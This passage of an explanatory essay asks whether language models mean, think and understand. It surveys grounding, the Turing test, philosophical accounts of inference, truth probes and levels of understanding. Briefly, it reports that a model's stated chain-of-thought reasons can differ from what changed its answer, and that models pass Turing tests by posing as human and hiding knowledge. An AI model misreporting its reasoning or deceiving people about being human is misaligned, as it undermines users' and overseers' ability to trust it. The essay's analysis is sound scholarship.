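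Schüle doubts that post-training can make this difference. He thinks it mainly controls a model's output without changing its internal representations much, and that earlier GPT models handled meaning similarly before developers added post-training. This is a serious objection if having a function requires a new structure. But selection can also preserve what already exists, as when evolution keeps eyes working even though it no longer changes them. Similarly, an old state could gain a new function if post-training keeps it for a new reason. A drawback of this reply is that two models with the same weights could differ in what their states mean, just because their histories differ.

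Raters also connect a model to lemons only imperfectly. They may reward an answer because it sounds confident or because they share its mistake, and the function of the selected states would then be to please raters. The account works best where the feedback depends on the facts. Millière and Buckner mention that designers' intentions might also give some artificial systems functions, much as a thermometer represents temperature because people built it to. Meaning would then depend on the people around the machine, which Harnad wanted to avoid.

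Cojocariu (2023) makes a more basic objection in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, arguing that grounding cannot come from selecting internal states because organisms achieve it by encountering a world that matters to them. Simple animals do this without language or any representations with content. Language then coordinates with this connection but can't create it. For an animal, a lemon is something to eat or avoid, while a model has nothing to gain or lose from one. On this view, a system without concerns of its own can't have grounding, however it is trained. The view has the same difficulty as Searle's, since no improvement in a model's use of "lemon" could count as evidence against it.

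### Images, sound and tools

The classic arguments describe a system that receives only text, but many current models also receive other kinds of input. In a later blog post about their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière note that models increasingly process images or sound as well as text, and that developers more often connect them to tools. In the textbook by van Duijn and colleagues, "LLM" can refer to any large transformer that processes language, code, images or commands for tools.

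A model can learn to connect words with images by training on pictures and their captions. It turns each picture and each caption into a vector of the same length, then predicts which belong together. If a photo of a lemon has the vector (3, 1) and the caption "a lemon on a plate" has (2, 1), their dot product is 3×2 + 1×1 = 7. If the caption "a parked lorry" has (−1, 2), its dot product with the photo is 3×(−1) + 1×2 = −1. Training raises the dot products of matching pairs and lowers those of mismatched pairs, so the vector for "lemon" comes to depend on what lemons look like. Researchers can add sound to such a system in the same way.

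How much training on images matters depends on how one defines meaning. It matters most on Harnad's view, because learning which visual features distinguish lemons from limes is close to what he proposed. A model trained on images is also no longer in the octopus's situation, since part of its training data isn't language. Bender and Koller could still say that a photo of a lemon doesn't reveal what a speaker wants to convey.

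Searle argued that adding a camera and motorised limbs would not make the system understand. The man in the room could receive the camera's signals as more symbols and hand out symbols that move the limbs, without knowing that one batch came from a lemon in front of the camera. This argument is only as strong as his original one, because it also assumes that the system understands nothing that the man doesn't.

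Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that images are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. A photo of a lemon has a shorter causal route to the fruit than text does, since light from the lemon produced it. But a model that learns to match photos with captions may have internal states whose only function is that matching. By the same reasoning, tools help most when they are part of training. If an agent orders lemons from a shop and training rewards it only when lemons arrive, the feedback depends on the fruit instead of a rater's opinion. Using a tool after training, while the weights stay fixed, gives the model new information about lemons but doesn't select any internal states.

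Experiments can partly answer whether sensory data improves a model's grasp of words. In *What Does It Mean to Understand Language?*, Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that models without such data struggle to represent sensory and motor features, such as how a lemon feels in the hand. They add that researchers disagree about which meanings text alone can convey. Some knowledge of sensory features can clearly come from language. A person who has never seen colours can learn from conversation that ripe lemons are yellow, and can use that fact to sort labelled paint tins or correct someone's mistake.

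### Shallow and deep understanding in the brain

The human brain provides a different kind of comparison, because part of it seems to specialise in language. This core language system, in the left frontal and temporal lobes, responds when people read, speak or listen to speech, but not when they do arithmetic or listen to music. Casto and colleagues propose that it produces only a shallow understanding, based on how people use words. For a deep understanding, they suggest, it has to pass its results to other systems, which build models of the situation a sentence describes.

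According to this proposal, in the sentence "Maria bit into the lemon, and her brother laughed", the language system works out who bit what. Other areas would add the sour taste, the face Maria made and her brother's reason for laughing.

Two findings support the claim that the language system is shallow. First, it responds as strongly to grammatical nonsense, such as Chomsky's sentence about colourless green ideas, as to plausible sentences, so it seems not to check them against knowledge of the world. Second, people with severe damage to the language system can still have intact concepts. For example, someone who can no longer produce or recognise the word "lemon" may still know how to use a lemon.

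The evidence that the brain passes content on is strong only for content about what people think. A network that includes an area above the right ear becomes active when people read about someone's beliefs, even if they aren't asked about the text. It also responds to silent films about what characters think, but not to a logically similar story about physical objects. Some evidence suggests that verbal physics problems engage areas for physical reasoning. For places, movements and images, the results are preliminary or disputed, and some studies have found no sign of a transfer. Activity in one of these areas doesn't guarantee deep understanding, because a person may try to picture a scene and fail.

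Casto and colleagues compare the language system to early text-only models such as GPT-2, which wrote fluently but were bad at using language to get things done. If a text-only model had only the equivalent of a language system, it would understand "lemon" only as a word that people use in certain ways. But the comparison doesn't show that training on text always leads to this result. Casto and colleagues cite studies in which larger text-only models developed separate specialisations for language and for other kinds of thinking, without anyone building them in. A network might therefore form a model of Maria, her brother and the lemon in its layers, as Othello-GPT formed a model of its board.

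Comparing brain areas with a language model's layers can't settle how well the person or the model understands a sentence. That would require a behavioural measure of depth of understanding, and Casto and colleagues report that researchers have not agreed on one even for people.

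## Do language models think, on any worked-out account of thinking?

Language models probably meet philosophers' least demanding accounts of thinking, but nobody has shown that they meet the strictest. Whether they meet the accounts in between depends on how they produce particular answers, which researchers only partly understand.

### Turing's game

Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, wanted to avoid defining "think". In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), he argued that if whether machines can think depended on how people commonly use the word, an opinion poll would have to settle the question, which he considered absurd. He proposed a game instead. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. A machine then takes the man's part,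 and the new question is whether the interrogator misidentifies the players as often as before.

In most modern versions of the Turing test, a machine and a person both claim to be the human. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, analysed 1,023 such games of up to five minutes each. Interrogators picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time when it was prompted to play an introverted young person who uses slang. Guessing would have produced 50%, so they chose GPT-4.5 more often than the real person. Without that persona, they chose it 36% of the time.

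Not everyone accepts that this was Turing's test. In *A Rigorous Turing Test* (2025), Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues point out that Turing set no time limit and used the game between a man and a woman as the baseline. They ran 37 games of each kind without a limit, and only one participant misidentified the model. But they tested GPT-4-Turbo, which is older than GPT-4.5, so the extra time may not explain the difference. They also report that when Jones and Bergen repeated their test with 15-minute games, interrogators correctly identified GPT-5 with a persona only 41% of the time. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), a model passed a test in Finnish, although the researchers had expected the language and culture to make imitation harder. Judges' final verdicts were right 47% of the time, but 36 games are too few for a precise estimate.

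Even an undisputed pass would not settle whether a model thinks, because the game measures imitation. Giving GPT-4.5 a persona in its prompt doubled its score, but presumably not its ability to think. ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s that follows written rules, scored 23% in the same experiment, about the same as GPT-4o without a persona (21%), though hardly anyone believes the two think equally well. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. Some judged a witness to be human because it had made a mistake or didn't know something, so a model can do better by hiding what it knows. Block's imaginary look-up machine shows that even a perfect score would leave open how a system produces its replies, which is what most philosophical accounts of thinking are about.

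### Taking one thing to support another

Paul Boghossian's account of inference is among the most demanding. Suppose Ana believes that it rained last night and comes to believe that the ground is wet. On his account, she has inferred this only if she takes the rain to support her conclusion. If the thought of rain merely set off the thought of wet ground, as a song can bring back a memory, she has inferred nothing.

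To meet this condition, a model would need beliefs and some appreciation of how one supports another. It can write "it rained, so the ground must be wet", but the experiments with planted hints show that the reasons in a chain of thought can differ from what changed the answer. The tracing of Claude 3.5 Haiku found that the model gets from Dallas to Austin through Texas, but having an intermediate step is not the same as appreciating that the step is a good one. So no one has shown that language models meet the condition, and it is hard to say what would show it. Boghossian denies that taking requires thoughts about one's own thoughts, which makes the condition less demanding but leaves it unclear what researchers should look for.

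Millière and Buckner report that many philosophers and cognitive scientists reject such accounts as too intellectual, because they exclude much of the reasoning that people do unconsciously and that animals may do. If the condition rules out most human reasoning, failing to meet it doesn't set models apart from people.

### Could a thinker be irrational throughout?

Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, argue directly that language models do not think:

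1. If ChatGPT thinks, it is rational.
2. If ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational.
3. Therefore, ChatGPT does not think.

A thinker is "rational" here if its inferences are mostly correct, and an inference is correct if its premises entail or confirm its conclusion. According to Gottlieb and colleagues, the second step depends on the claim that any premise a model believes would be about patterns of tokens. For example, "Paris" often follows "the capital of France is", but this is a fact about English, and a model that inferred something about a city in France from it would be mistaken about what the evidence shows. If the model's conclusions are also only about tokens, its inferences may be correct, but it is not thinking about the world.

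Stoljar and Zhang support the first step with an extreme case. If a creature never responded correctly to its evidence, they say, it would be better to conclude that it isn't a thinker than that it is a hopelessly irrational one.

Gottlieb and colleagues reply that irrationality requires thinking. An irrational being makes incorrect inferences, but these are still inferences, and making inferences is a way of thinking. This holds on Boghossian's account too, since someone can take a bad reason to be a good one.

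The reply is convincing about single mistakes, but Stoljar and Zhang's claim is about a being that makes only mistakes. A pupil's wrong answer counts as an inference partly because the pupil gets other things right. If every answer were unrelated to the question, the teacher might well wonder whether the pupil was inferring anything. Stoljar and Zhang can therefore accept that every irrational being thinks and still deny that a being could be irrational all the time.

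Their second step is easier to attack because it assumes that a model's internal states can only be about tokens, which is disputed, as the previous section explained. If Coelho Mollo and Millière are right that post-training can give those states the function of representing lemons or cities, then a model's premises can be about the world and may support its conclusions quite often.

### Thinking by association

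Gottlieb and colleagues argue that if language models have mental states at all, those states probably follow one another only by association, rather than by inference. We still call it thinking when someone hears "unscrupulous" and thinks of lawyers without drawing any conclusion.

They propose testing what can break a link between two mental states. Suppose someone eats lutefisk, a Scandinavian fish dish, and then vomits. The smell now makes them feel sick, even after they learn that the fish had been poisoned and that lutefisk itself is harmless. Only two kinds of treatment work on an associative link. In extinction, one thing appears repeatedly without the other until the link fades, as when a dog hears a bell many times without getting food. In counterconditioning, the link acquires a new, opposite value, for instance through punishment. Unlike an associative link, an inference can also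 change in response to reasons.

Gottlieb and colleagues apply the test to four ways of changing what a model does:

- **More pretraining.** A model trained only on "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" will put "furiously" after "sleep". If developers then train it on Wikipedia, where the two words rarely occur together, the link weakens. This is extinction.
- **Post-training on human ratings.** If raters give low scores to replies such as "that's a stupid question", the model stops producing them. This is counterconditioning.
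- **Changing settings such as the temperature.** This changes the output without targeting any particular link, so it reveals nothing about the link's nature, much like wiring an electrode into someone's brain.
- **Chatting.** A user can tell a model that Baltimore is not in Texas, and the model may then stop calling it the capital of Texas. This looks like giving it a reason.

Gottlieb and colleagues argue that a chat message can't give a model a reason to act on. They say that a reason can move a thinker only if the thinker believes it, and that a model's beliefs would have to be stored in its weights. Chatting leaves the weights unchanged, so on their account a message can't give the model a new belief.

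This step is doubtful. People with severe amnesia can't form lasting memories of a conversation, but they can follow an argument and change their answer because of it. Whatever holds the new information in their minds is temporary. A model's activations could play the same role, since they change with every message. Gottlieb and colleagues also concede that learning from examples in a prompt doesn't look much like association. Given the pairs 1 → 3, 2 → 5 and 3 → 7, a model can answer that 4 goes with 9, apparently by using the rule y = 2x + 1.

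Another problem with their test is that it judges a link by how training changes it rather than by how it works. The small transformer that learned to track variables was trained by the same kind of gradual adjustment, so the test would suggest that it works by association. Yet interventions showed it following chains of assignments step by step. Gottlieb and colleagues say only that a link that passes their test is probably associative, so evidence from inside a network can outweigh the test result.

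### Rules that work for any content

The philosopher Nicholas Shea distinguishes association from inference by the kind of computation involved. A model that has learned to write "cat" after "Curiosity killed the" has a content-specific link, which works only for those words. The rule "if A then B; A; therefore B" works the same way whether A is about rain or the stock market. On accounts of this kind, reasoning involves computations that, like this rule, don't depend on particular contents.

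Researchers can test this requirement, and the results differ between small networks and chatbots. The variable-tracking network clearly meets it. Models trained on ordinary text have a circuit for some syllogisms, which works even when the terms are meaningless letters, but their knowledge of the world can interfere with it.

Experiments on grammar show a similar mixture. Anyone who understands "Jerry loves Paul" can also understand "Paul loves Jerry", which suggests a rule for combining words. Millière and Buckner report that standard transformers are nearly perfect at putting known words into familiar sentence structures. In one set of tests, though, the models failed almost completely at structures more deeply nested than those in their training data. Researchers later traced part of the failure to quirks of the test, and removing those quirks improved performance significantly.

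Jake Quilty-Dunn and Eric Mandelbaum set a stricter standard, on which the rule must also operate on representations with sentence-like parts and be built into the system. It is an open question whether a transformer's vectors have such parts. They also accept that a system may have a rule but rarely follow it because other factors interfere. This allows for human error, but it also means that behaviour can't settle whether a rule is built in, so a model's mistakes don't show that it lacks the rule.

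Floridi and colleagues take a middle position on abduction, or inferring the best explanation, as when a doctor reasons from symptoms to a disease. They cite work in which GPT-4 was good at explaining medical symptoms and crime scenes, but they conclude that LLMs have a "stochastic core" and only appear to perform abduction. They base this on how LLMs generate text from probabilities, but that process doesn't show whether the weights contain general rules.

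People would not pass a pure version of Shea's test either, because their judgements of syllogisms also depend on whether they believe the conclusion. Shea thinks human concepts support both kinds of computation. So the useful question is how much of a particular answer comes from a general rule.

### What a lioness can infer

Cameron Buckner proposes a minimal standard for inference that some animals can meet. Lions don't usually hunt giraffes, whose kicks are dangerous, but one population learned that a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed can't kick. When a lioness sees a giraffe there, she recognises the situation as safe and attacks. She applies no logical rule and doesn't need to think in sentences. Buckner regards her judgement as an inference because it compares the present case flexibly with earlier ones and takes the context into account. Her inference can also be wrong, as when the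 sand is slightly too shallow to trap the giraffe and she gets kicked.

Millière and Buckner say a language model reasons in this sense only if general, structure-sensitive procedures guide its internal steps and it does more than activate memorised pairs of inputs and outputs. Current models probably meet this standard on at least some tasks. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku named California's capital when researchers replaced its internal representation of Texas with that of California, so it wasn't just using a memorised link from "Dallas" to "Austin".

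Buckner's account may count too many systems as thinking. A spam filter also sorts new messages by their similarity to old ones, so his supporters have to say how much flexibility thinking requires. The account also undermines the contrast between association and inference that Gottlieb and colleagues rely on, because Buckner treats inference as a refined form of association. On his view, a model could think by association and still make inferences.

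### Taking everyday talk literally

Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2025) begin with what people say about chatbots. As Millière and Buckner explain the view, we reliably identify acts such as answering a question, in chatbots as in people, and we need no theory of the mind to do so. If we ask ChatGPT for the capital of France and it replies "Paris", we say that it answered, and we mean this literally. Cappelen and Dever add that answering makes sense only as part of a larger set of mental states, including some beliefs and an intention to respond, so our grounds for saying that ChatGPT answered are also grounds for saying that it believes things.

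This account is appealing because it requires no evidence from inside the model, but that is also its main problem. Block's look-up machine would also seem to answer questions. A critic can accept that ChatGPT "answers" in the sense that a search engine does, but deny that this involves beliefs. Cappelen and Dever would then have to show that "answers" means the same for chatbots as for people.

Usage is also less settled than it would have to be for the argument to work. *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand* (2026), by the blogger Andy Masley, quotes Turing's prediction that by the end of the 20th century one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". People do now speak of machines thinking, but others still contradict them.

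### Testing for beliefs

Other philosophers want to find a belief inside the model before they attribute one to it. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein look at both internal representations and dispositions to act. Millière and Buckner report that Goldstein and Levinstein find good evidence for representations but consider it debatable whether these amount to beliefs, partly because a model's answers can change with the wording of the prompt. A person who said the capital of France was Lyon when asked one way and Paris when asked another wouldn't seem to have a settled belief about it.

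Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein (2024) list four conditions for an internal state to count as something like a belief:

- **Accuracy.** The state tends to match the truth.
- **Coherence.** It respects logic, so a model that represents a statement as true represents its negation as false.
- **Uniformity.** The same method can read it in different subject areas.
- **Use.** The model relies on it to produce its output.

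Researchers look for such a state by training probes on the activations for true and false statements. Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes which worked on plain statements did worse than chance on the negations of those same statements. To see how that can happen, suppose that a probe has learned only whether two names go together:

| Statement | Truth | Probe's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | True | True |
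| Paris is in Japan | False | False |
| Paris is not in France | False | True |
| Paris is not in Japan | True | False |

The probe gets both plain statements right and both negated ones wrong, where guessing would be right half the time. If it had been tested only on plain statements, it would have seemed to have found a belief.

The failure shows that those probes had not found a representation of truth, but the models might still have one. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposed that a probe's success depends more on the language model than on the probe, and tested this on Llama models with 7 to 70 billion weights. Its standard for success was modest, requiring only that a probe rank true statements above false ones more often than chance.

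Newer results are better but uneven. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reviews several of them. Probes have generalized well to simple logical changes in a statement, but less well to difficult exam and trivia questions. Probes trained on a single task failed on others, while training on more than 40 varied data sets helped. Another study found that probes may not generalize between kinds of truth, such as facts about the world and facts within a story. Coherence therefore looks more achievable than it did in 2024, and uniformity is now the harder condition to meet.

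Measuring how strongly a model believes something is harder still. The model that completed "The capital of France is" with a probability of 98% for " Paris" gave most of the remaining 2% to words that can begin other true statements about the city, so that 2% doesn't measure doubt about the capital. According to Millière and Buckner, Geoff Keeling and Winnie Street argue more generally that there is no reliable way to infer confidence in a claim from the probability of a token. Asking the model how sure it is doesn't solve the problem, because its reply is also generated text.

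### Three levels of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz distinguish three kinds of understanding rather than treating the question as yes-or-no. They take understanding something to mean grasping how its parts or aspects are connected, and they link each kind of understanding to a mechanism that researchers can look for.

**Conceptual understanding** connects different appearances of the same thing. The Golden Gate Bridge feature does this by responding to both descriptions and pictures of the bridge. Another feature responds to the word "eye" in several languages, to the colon in the smiley ":)" and to computer code that draws eyes.

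**Understanding the state of the world** means connecting concepts into facts and keeping track of changes. A model has this understanding if it writes "Michael Jordan is a basketball player" because it has linked a representation of Jordan to a representation of basketball players, rather than only because those words often occur together.

**Principled understanding** connects many facts through a rule. The best examples come from grokking, in which a network that seemed only to memorise its training examples suddenly begins to solve new ones. The network usually becomes simpler at the same time, as if it had replaced a long list with a formula. The network that adds with sines and cosines changed in this way.

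The higher mechanisms don't replace the lower ones, and a model may use several in parallel for the same question. Beckmann and Queloz see this as a difference from human thinking, although people also know 7 × 8 by heart and can work it out by adding. This affects how far a model can be trusted, because a shortcut that works on one question may fail on the next, where a general procedure would have worked.

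The three levels fit the mixed evidence better than a single verdict does, but they don't settle whether "understanding" is the right word. A critic who thinks understanding requires conscious experience or contact with the world can accept every listed mechanism and still not call it understanding. The evidence is also weakest for the highest level, where the clearest examples are small networks trained on one task.

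### The accounts side by side

| Account | What it requires | Present verdict for language models |
|---|---|---|
| Turing's game | The interrogator goes wrong as often as with a man and a woman | Newer models pass some timed versions; an older one failed without a time limit |
| Boghossian | Taking the premises to support the conclusion | Not shown, and hard to test |
| Stoljar and Zhang | Mostly correct responses to evidence about the world | No, if models' states are only about tokens, which is disputed |
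| Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum | A built-in formal rule that works on sentence-like representations | Open |
| Shea | Computations that work for any content | Yes in some small networks; partly in models trained on text |
| Buckner | Flexible judgements based on similarity to earlier cases | Probably yes on some tasks |
| Gottlieb and colleagues, on association | Mental states linked by association | Yes, if models have mental states |
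| Cappelen and Dever | Acts that we ordinarily and literally describe as answering | Yes, if "answer" means the same for chatbots and people |
| Herrmann and Levinstein, on belief | Accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use | Partly met; uniformity is the main gap |
| Beckmann and Queloz, on understanding | Grasping connections between appearances, facts or principles | Good evidence for concepts; principles only in some cases |

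### Which disagreements are about words?

Whether association counts as thinking is a question about how to use the word "thinking". Two people can agree about every experiment even if one reserves the word for inference and the other also uses it for associations, such as the jump from "unscrupulous" to "lawyer". Whether understanding requires consciousness is also a question about words, as long as both sides agree on whether models are conscious.

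Without deciding what "thinking" means, researchers could find out whether a chatbot uses a general rule for a given kind of problem and whether one probe can distinguish true statements from false ones in every subject.

Some disputes combine the two. Everyone agrees that a chat changes a model's activations but not its weights. Gottlieb and colleagues conclude that the model gains no belief, but this follows only if beliefs must be stored in the weights. Settling the matter would require philosophers to decide whether a temporary state can be a belief, and researchers to find out whether the model's temporary states do what beliefs do.

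A dispute about words can still have practical effects. Masley, who argues that current models do think, observes that people who deny it usually infer that AI can't plan or discover anything new. Those are factual claims, and they don't follow from a definition. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose some of its rhymes before it wrote the line, and an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, whether or not either was thinking. It is just as risky to infer too much from the claim that a model does think. Someone who accepts that claim on one of the looser accounts may assume that the model has stable beliefs or can report its own reasons, and the evidence for both is much weaker.
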